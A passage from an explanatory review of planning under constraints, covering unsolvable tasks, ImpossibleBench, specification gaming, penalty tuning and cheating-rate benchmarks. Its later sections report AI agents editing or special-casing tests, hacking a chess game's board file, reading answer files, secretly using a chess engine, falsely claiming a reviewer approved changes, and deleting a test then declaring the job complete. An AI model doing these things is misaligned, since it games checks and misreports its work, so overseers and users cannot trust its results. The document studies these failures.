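| Tractor and trailer, acceleration limited | 81 / 19 | 80 / 20 | 98 / 0 |

In two trials in the last row, Safe MPD broke no constraint but failed to park. It guarantees safety but not arrival. Such failures were rare, probably because the planner compares so many paths and favours those that reach the parking space. Kim and colleagues note that applying a safety check only to the final path often makes that path too cautious.

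The success rates for guidance may be too high, because a trial counted as a success if the planned path entered the parking space safely, even if the vehicle could not have driven it. Projection produced safe, drivable paths for the car, but took about 33 minutes per path with only six obstacles. It reached the one-hour limit in every trial with a trailer. Safe MPD took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds.

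### The robot that freezes

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that move through crowds of walking people. When a crowd becomes dense enough, the planner may classify every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. It satisfies the constraint against hitting people but doesn't reach its goal, although a workable path usually exists.

If a planner has to allow for a pedestrian being anywhere within a metre of the predicted position, a few pedestrians can block a whole corridor. Trautman and Krause argued that more certain predictions would not solve the problem, because the planner would also need to account for people making room for each other. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a gap of 60 cm between them, and the robot needs 80 cm. A planner that predicts each person's path with no uncertainty, but assumes that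 neither will react to the robot, finds no way through. If each person moves 10 cm aside, the robot fits.

One alternative is to predict the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, including how they give way to each other. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, this method chose paths about as good as those of real pedestrians, or better. A planner with artificially reduced uncertainty was still too cautious.

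Correcting whole paths or planning for a safe stop would not free the frozen robot, because the planner's model of the crowd contains no safe path. Even a sound and complete planner would correctly report that the task is unsolvable. The mistake is predicting that nobody will step aside. But a robot that relies on people stepping aside may hit someone who doesn't, so it still needs to be able to stop in time.

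## Tests in which no plan can meet the constraint

Sometimes a constraint rules out every valid plan, and the right answer is that no plan can satisfy both the goal and the constraint. LexiCon and CAPSafe contain only solvable tasks, so they can't test whether a planner would give that answer. Testing this requires unsolvable tasks, which also show which requirement a planner abandons when it returns a plan anyway.

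### A goal that breaks the rule

CoPE's toy-block task, from Huang and colleagues, is small enough to check by hand. A red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them. The robot must reverse the order of the red and blue blocks, and once it starts moving them, no stack may be more than one block high.

The robot has to lift the red block first, because any other move leaves red on top of blue. It can then only put the red block on the table. From there it can pick up any of the three blocks, but it can only put them down on the table. Counting the start, the robot can reach five states, and the blue block is on the red one in none of them, which proves the task is unsolvable.

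A planner can still respond in several ways:

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a step | Use a "swap" action that the robot does not have | The plan cannot run |
| Drop the constraint | Put red on the table, then put blue on red | The plan is valid but builds a stack of two |
| Drop the goal | Put red on the table and stop | The plan is compliant but blue is never on red |
| Report the conflict | Explain the problem and ask which requirement can change | Correct |

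Huang and colleagues write some rules into the preconditions of actions, so a verifier may be unable to tell an invented step from a dropped constraint, as in LexiCon.

CoPE also does little to encourage models to report a conflict. The instruction for direct planning is "Write the plan that would solve this problem", which doesn't mention that a plan might not exist. The paper's formal definitions exclude rules that leave no plan, although its own examples include one, the height limit.

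### Recognising an unsolvable planning task

Tests of whether models recognise unsolvable tasks need to measure both how many of these tasks a model identifies and how many solvable tasks it wrongly calls unsolvable. Without the second measure, a model that called every task unsolvable would get a perfect score.

In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) cites this figure and reports a broader test, with 40 solvable tasks and ten unsolvable ones. Each unsolvable task was a solvable one with a small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city of a delivery task or cutting a server's capacity below the demand it had to absorb.

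The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash with nine prompting methods, and always told the model how to declare a task unsolvable. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly claimed once that no plan existed, so a model that called a task impossible was almost always right.

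When models had to write a whole plan at once, 13 of their 22 correct answers were for one easy task, in which neither of a robot's grippers could ever pick up a ball. Being good at planning did not ensure that a model could recognise unsolvable tasks. With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones.

When the models acted step by step in a simulator, about nine in ten of their failures to recognise an unsolvable task ended in a precondition violation. Failures on solvable tasks ended the same way 84% of the time, so most of the violations on unsolvable tasks may be ordinary planning mistakes rather than a response to the impossible goal.

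All four models are old, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose ones without built-in long reasoning. The benchmark *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests more recent models on everyday planning problems in Bangla, such as choosing purchases within a budget and arranging appointments. GPT-6 Luna's plan accuracy fell from 96% on easy problems to 69% on hard ones, but *BANGLAPLAN* reports that harder problems did not similarly reduce models' ability to detect that no solution exists.

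That is encouraging, but models in this benchmark also did better when choosing a label than when constructing an answer. A model can choose the label "infeasible" without finding the conflict. Hazra and colleagues suspected that models took a similar shortcut on their logic puzzles.

### The river-crossing dispute

Apple's river-crossing tests, described earlier, included unsolvable cases without identifying them as unsolvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

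The limit of five for a three-seat boat was already known for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. John McCarthy published a variant with this limit in 1998, and *LLM+AL* (2025), a paper on reasoning about actions, reuses it along with other variants of his.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the comment that raised the objection, Lawsen (2025) also argued that models had received zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment includes no transcripts or counts showing that any model did so.

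In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's researchers told models that the solution "must be a list of boat moves" and analysed only answers in the requested format. If a model replied only that the crossing was impossible, the researchers may have left its answer out instead of counting it as a failure. The published scores therefore can't show how often models noticed that no solution existed.

Apple's researchers also found that models reasoned for less time once a puzzle became difficult enough. This happened even in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle that always has a solution, so the impossibility of a task can't be the only explanation.

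### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. One program had to count the numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The correct answer is 2, for 12 and 18, but the altered test expected 3.

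A "one-off" change alters the expected answer in a single test. A "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no program can legitimately pass both.

These agents write code instead of plans, but the conflict has the same structure. Passing the tests is the goal, and following the specification is the constraint. A program can pass the tests only by violating the specification. Zhong and colleagues told models to put the specification first, so they call passing the tests cheating.

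GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs, counted calls so that the same input could give different answers, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

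Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions and on what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how three changes affected these rates on conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before and after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and explain flawed tests | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92 → 1 |
| Allow several submissions, with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33 → 38 |
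| Let the model end the task by flagging it for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54 → 9; o3: 49 → 12 |

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write special cases for them.

The option to flag a task comes closest to letting a planner answer that no plan exists. The SWE-bench instructions already told models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the agent still had to complete a fixed number of turns and received feedback whenever a submission failed. Flagging the task ended it immediately. GPT-5 and o3 seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to stop. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

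Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 short Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of their 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. But Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks.

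The models that cheated usually identified the conflict in their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek did so 95% of the time but clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time. In the planning tests, by contrast, models rarely gave any sign of detecting that a task was unsolvable.

Ozer and Nti also gave the agent ambiguous instructions, telling it to follow the specification but making passing every test the condition for accepting the work. When they added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating therefore came from how models resolved the two competing instructions. But a clear priority is not always enough. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions.

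### Explaining the conflict

If a planner reports only that no plan exists, the user has to find out why. Planning researchers have developed ways to identify the conflict and suggest changes.

In 2020, Eifler and colleagues described how to find sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together, but in which removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to answer users who ask why a task is unsolvable or what they would have to give up to make it solvable.

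Suppose the toy-block task also requires the yellow block to end on the table. The three requirements cannot all hold, but the yellow block has nothing to do with the problem. A useful report would leave it out of the explanation:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | "Blue must end on red" and "no stack may be more than one block high" |
| Reason | The goal is itself a stack of two, and the height limit still applies at the end |
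| Option 1 | Allow stacks of two: put red on the table, then put blue on red |
| Option 2 | Give up the goal: put red on the table and leave all three blocks there |

A verifier can check both options by running their plans. The user then decides whether the height limit matters more than the goal.

Göbelbecker and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a planner should look for "excuses", which *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) describes as changes to the original task that would make it solvable. Raising the height limit to two is a helpful change. Starting with the blue block already on the red one would also work, because the robot would have nothing to do, but that doesn't help someone whose blocks are in a different order.

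Another approach is to satisfy as many requirements as possible, which Freuder and Wallace studied in 1992 as partial constraint satisfaction. In the block example, the planner can satisfy two of the three requirements by giving up either the goal or the height limit. Since both options satisfy the same number of requirements, someone has to specify which matters more, for example by setting penalties as in PDDL3. If the height limit is a safety rule, the planner should treat it as hard, give up the goal, and tell the user.

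Finding a full explanation can take a lot of computation, because the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls explaining unsolvability a largely open and understudied problem. It proposes finding waypoints that every plan must pass through and showing that the planner cannot reach one of them. In a delivery problem, the explanation might be that every route needs a truck in the destination city and there isn't one.

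### When "no plan exists" earns nothing

Many scoring systems give one point for a working plan and nothing for any other answer. On an unsolvable task, an invented plan and a correct report that no plan exists both score zero, so training on that task alone would not favour either. Solvable tasks create the incentive to invent plans, because an attempt sometimes succeeds and "no plan exists" never scores. A model may then learn to always attempt a plan, even when a task is unsolvable.

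A short calculation shows how credit for correct reports changes this. Let u be the probability that a task is unsolvable, and p the probability that the planner succeeds if the task is solvable. An attempt earns an average of (1 − u)p. If a correct report earns nothing, reporting never scores better than trying, even when the task is 99% likely to be unsolvable. If a correct report earns one point, reporting scores better when

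u > p / (1 + p).

The threshold is about 47% for a planner that solves 90% of solvable tasks and about 9% for one that solves 10%, so a weak planner would score higher by calling many solvable tasks impossible. Deducting one point for each false report of impossibility raises the weak planner's threshold to about 52%. Scoring therefore needs to reward correct reports and penalise false ones.

Some training rewards could discourage honest reports even more strongly. In both *SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa*, an unreadable answer receives −1, the lowest possible reward. A sentence explaining that no plan exists would probably count as unreadable and so score worse than a plan with an impossible step.

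*TSLM* (2026) offers some evidence that training affects whether a model recognises unsolvable problems. It trained a language model to explore several lines of reasoning as a tree, then tested it on 100 unsolvable cases of the Game of 24, in which the player combines numbers using arithmetic to make 24. The model correctly stopped without an answer in 97 cases. Three baseline methods, including one that used GRPO, recognised none of the cases as unsolvable and invented answers. The paper attributes this to the lack of unsolvable examples in the baselines' training. Because the baselines without GRPO also failed, the reward cannot be the only cause. Training the same planner with and without credit for correctly reporting that no plan exists would separate the effect of the reward from that of the examples.

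Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training models to reason made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. An Alignment Forum post, *why do models task game*, reports that models which cheat more often on agentic tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent command-line tool. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency and notes that both behaviors could reflect the developers' priorities.

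Changing the available answers can help without retraining, as it did when GPT-5 could flag a coding task for a human. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their models a similar option, and the models rarely used it. The conflict may have been easier to see in the coding task, where two contradictory tests can appear side by side. To see that a missing truck makes a plan impossible, the planner must first work out that every delivery needs it.

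## Objectives that reward compliance without a working plan

A planner that is allowed to report a conflict may still return a different answer if that answer scores higher. On solvable tasks, scoring can also rank a plan that does nothing, or one that breaks a rule, above the plan the user wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

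In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm had to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had found a way to earn the reward. A fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and aligned with the top of the blue one.

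### Gaming or an ordinary mistake

Under this definition, an output counts as gaming only if it scores well on the objective the planner was given. The BabyAI plan from o3, which stopped at its first action, left the green door locked but earned no credit from LexiCon, so it was a mistake rather than gaming.

If LexiCon had awarded one point for each constraint obeyed and ignored the goal, o3's plan would have earned two points out of three, because its agent never left room 1 and never moved the box. DeepSeek R1's plan, which apparently reached the ball and broke only the rule about the box, would also have earned two. A planner trained on that score would get no reward for reaching the ball.

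An objective rewards compliance over a working plan only if a compliant plan that misses the goal scores higher than a solution. *SLoSa*'s reward doesn't meet this condition, because it ranks stopping short of the goal above a failed attempt but below a solution.

Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate gaming from welcome ingenuity, such as the AlphaGo move that surprised human Go experts and helped the program win. Formal planning tasks are easier to judge because a verifier can check whether a plan meets both the goal and the constraints. The result can still be wrong if the task description doesn't match what the user wants.

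### How the best-scoring plan can be the wrong one

Suppose a rule forbids a four-action route to the goal, and the shortest route that obeys the rule takes 14 actions, as in BabyAI. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score, which is the number of actions, plus a penalty λ if the plan breaks the rule, plus a penalty g if it misses the goal. The four-action route scores 4 + λ, and the 14-action route scores 14. Doing nothing breaks no rule but misses the goal, so it scores g.

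| λ | g | Quick plan | Compliant plan | Do nothing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 10 | Quick plan |
| 20 | 10 | 24 | 14 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 14 | 20 | Compliant plan |

The robot chooses the compliant plan only if λ is above 10 and g is above 14. A designer who sees the robot break the rule in the first row might raise λ, but that alone makes the robot stop moving. Raising λ further, even to a million, would not help because the robot is already obeying the rule, so the designer needs to raise the penalty g instead.

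A plan whose first action is impossible also scores g, because it takes no actions and misses the goal. Unless the score adds a separate penalty for precondition violations, stopping scores no better than producing a plan that cannot run.

The right value of g depends on the task. A penalty of 20 is enough here, but if the shortest compliant plan took 25 actions, doing nothing would again score best. Setting g higher than the cost of any plan the robot might need avoids this problem, and so does ranking every solution above every plan that isn't a solution.

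Rewards for partial progress can also give the highest score to behaviour that never reaches the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. A potential-based reward avoids this by giving each position a value and rewarding the agent only for changes in that value. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, moving forward earns points, moving back loses the same number, and a full circle earns nothing.

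### Replacing the penalty with a limit

Choosing the penalty λ by hand is difficult, so researchers often set a limit on harm and learn λ during training. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) traces to a 1999 book by Altman. The process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for doing the task, and a separate cost for harm. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_R is the average total reward per run, J_C is the average total cost per run, and d is the limit.

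Many methods turn this into a single objective with a multiplier λ, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) writes as

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d).

Training improves the policy on L and adjusts the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 25, the average cost is 35 and η is 0.1, then λ rises by 1. If the average cost falls to 15, λ falls by 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

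In the route example, suppose g is 20, η is 1, and the limit allows the robot to break the rule in one run out of ten. In each round, the planner picks the plan with the best score, and then λ changes. λ starts at 0, so the planner picks the quick plan and λ rises by 0.9 per round. After 12 rounds, λ has reached 10.8 and the planner switches to the compliant plan. λ then falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 10, when the planner picks the quick plan once and λ returns to 10.8. The robot therefore breaks the rule in one round out of ten, exactly what the limit allows, and takes 13 actions on average instead of 14.

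Real training can swing back and forth in a similar way. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, training with a fixed penalty did not guarantee that harm would stay below the limit. The basic adjustable multiplier kept harm close to the limit, but its fluctuations prevented consistent compliance, and it often earned the lowest reward of the methods tested. A version with a steadier rule for adjusting the multiplier met the limits consistently and usually outperformed the other methods. The basic multiplier's low reward was therefore due partly to how it enforced the limit. Tighter limits also lowered the reward of agents trained with it.

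### An average limit allows single violations

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a limit of 25 on average cost. A policy with a cost of zero in 90 out of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10. It meets the limit comfortably, although one run in ten has a cost four times the limit. The multiplier does not prevent this because it responds only to the average.

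If costs can't be negative, a limit of zero does express "never", since any harmful run with a nonzero probability would raise the average above zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit in such cases because any higher limit requires choosing an arbitrary amount of acceptable risk. Other methods limit the probability of harm, or the harm in each state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the remaining budget during a run and uses it to set a maximum cost for the next action.

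A zero limit removes the need to choose λ but does not change g. An idle robot causes no harm, so it meets even the strictest limit. If the penalty for missing the goal is only 10, the idle robot still scores better than the 14-action plan.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Engineers who check computer hardware have long had to deal with vacuous compliance. They write rules such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and a program called a model checker tests whether every possible run of the design satisfies them. A design that never sends a request satisfies this rule. Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that new designs typically satisfied some rules in this way during their first checks, and that these vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the assumptions about the design's surroundings.

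Beer and colleagues developed a method to detect vacuous passes, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much wider range of rules in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. The check replaces part of the rule to make it stricter, then tests the design again. For the request rule, it can replace "is eventually followed by a grant" with a condition that is always false. The stricter rule holds only if no request ever occurs, so a design that passes it obeyed the original rule vacuously. If the design fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. The design obeys the original rule, so a grant follows that request and the run shows the rule working as intended.

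The same check works for the Safety Chip's rule that a robot that has opened the fridge must close it. The stricter version forbids opening the fridge, so any plan that passes it obeys the original rule vacuously. This isn't always a fault, since a good plan for fetching an apple doesn't open the fridge if there is an apple on the table. The result is worrying when the plan also fails to reach its goal, or when a planner hardly ever triggers the rule across many tasks, as with Qwen2.5-VL-32B's perfect score on one type of safety condition in the household tests.

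The check does not help with a simple prohibition such as "never unlock the green door", because the rule has no "if" part that might never come true. A robot that stands still and a robot that uses the purple door instead both pass, and only the goal test distinguishes them.

### Staying still or defeating the check

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that had to cross a small island to a goal without entering the water, in a test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two squares, which kept it safe but never brought it to the goal. A second agent, which also received information about how safe each state was, explored much more of the island. The two agents were meant to differ only in this information, so the first agent's behaviour was at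 least partly due to lacking it.

Cheating is easier to count than inaction, because it usually leaves a record of forbidden actions. In 2025, the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than o3. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won fairly and hacked the game in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

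*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. A model passed by submitting a secret text string, which was meant to prove that it had broken into the system. Without an instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In many of the other passes, they had found a published answer online or read the file containing the string.

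In another set of experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of these agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. The amount of gaming a flawed check produces therefore also depends on an agent's earlier experience.

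In these chess, hacking and coding tests, the agents got around a check on success. They reached the measured goal but broke a rule that the score didn't cover. A score that measures only rule compliance creates the opposite incentive, because it rewards an agent for following the rules even if it makes no progress toward the goal.

Agents also bypass safety checks. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research group Transluce. About 2% included a severe case of evading oversight, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. A similar share included a severe case of misreporting success. One agent that had to convert tests to a new format deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that the job was complete.

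These rates depend on how researchers detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of its own tests for cheating, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes and uses a program to reliably detect when an agent exploits one. This method doesn't count other loopholes that agents find themselves.

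### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that scores 20 models by the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The table gives the rates for nine of the models.

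| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Small differences between models may not be meaningful, since the confidence intervals can be wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

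The score combines different kinds of failure, and some are the reverse of compliance without a working plan. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Its plan worked but crossed a boundary. The score also doesn't measure how often agents finish their tasks honestly, so an agent that did nothing would have a cheating rate of 0%.

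Krakovna and colleagues warned that better learning algorithms can find loopholes in a flawed objective that weaker ones miss. In the tracker's results, one of the strongest models has the lowest cheating rate, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5. These results don't contradict the warning, which assumes that the objective stays the same. Developers also change the training objectives between models, and a model that can find a loophole may have learned not to use it.

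### Can ability and objective be separated?

Separating failures of a planner's ability from failures of its objective may seem artificial, because training shapes both. If a reward favours inaction, the model stops practising long plans and never learns to write them. Correcting the reward afterwards may have no immediate effect, so the failure looks like a lack of ability even though the reward caused it.

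In a chess test of OpenAI's Astra, Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed. The original prompt asked Astra to show its ability to beat a top chess program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. In five further games, Astra never used the engine and lost every time. Since the model was the same, the new wording explains the change in behaviour. The losses show that Astra also could not win without the engine. Hoang suggests that the original wording was ambiguous enough to make using the engine a reasonable interpretation, and so not clearly cheating.

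Kouremetis also kept the models fixed and changed only the instructions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more often when told not to, but each model attempted only 23 exercises per prompt, so a small increase could be due to chance.

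Leike and colleagues built a similar distinction into their test environments. Each environment has a hidden score that measures what the designers want, separate from the reward the agent receives. If the two differ, the environment tests for a fault in the specification. If they match and the agent still does badly, the fault lies elsewhere, for example in how the agent handles unfamiliar conditions.

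Changing one factor at a time can fail when both contribute to the problem. In the route example with λ at 20, suppose one planner can find the 14-action plan and another can only choose between the quick plan and doing nothing.

| Penalty for missing the goal | Planner that can find the compliant plan | Planner that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 20 | Follows the compliant plan | Does nothing |

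The weaker planner with a penalty of 10 stays idle if the designer only raises the penalty or only improves the search. Someone who tried each change separately might conclude that neither matters, when the robot needs both. Testing all four combinations of penalty and search avoids that mistake.

When the objective is a training reward, the comparison requires training two copies of the same model on the same problems with different rewards, as Qi and colleagues did for CARL. If both copies still do nothing, researchers can give each the opening steps of a known solution and see whether it finishes the plan. A copy that finishes has at least some of the necessary skill, so a lack of ability can't fully explain why it did nothing before.
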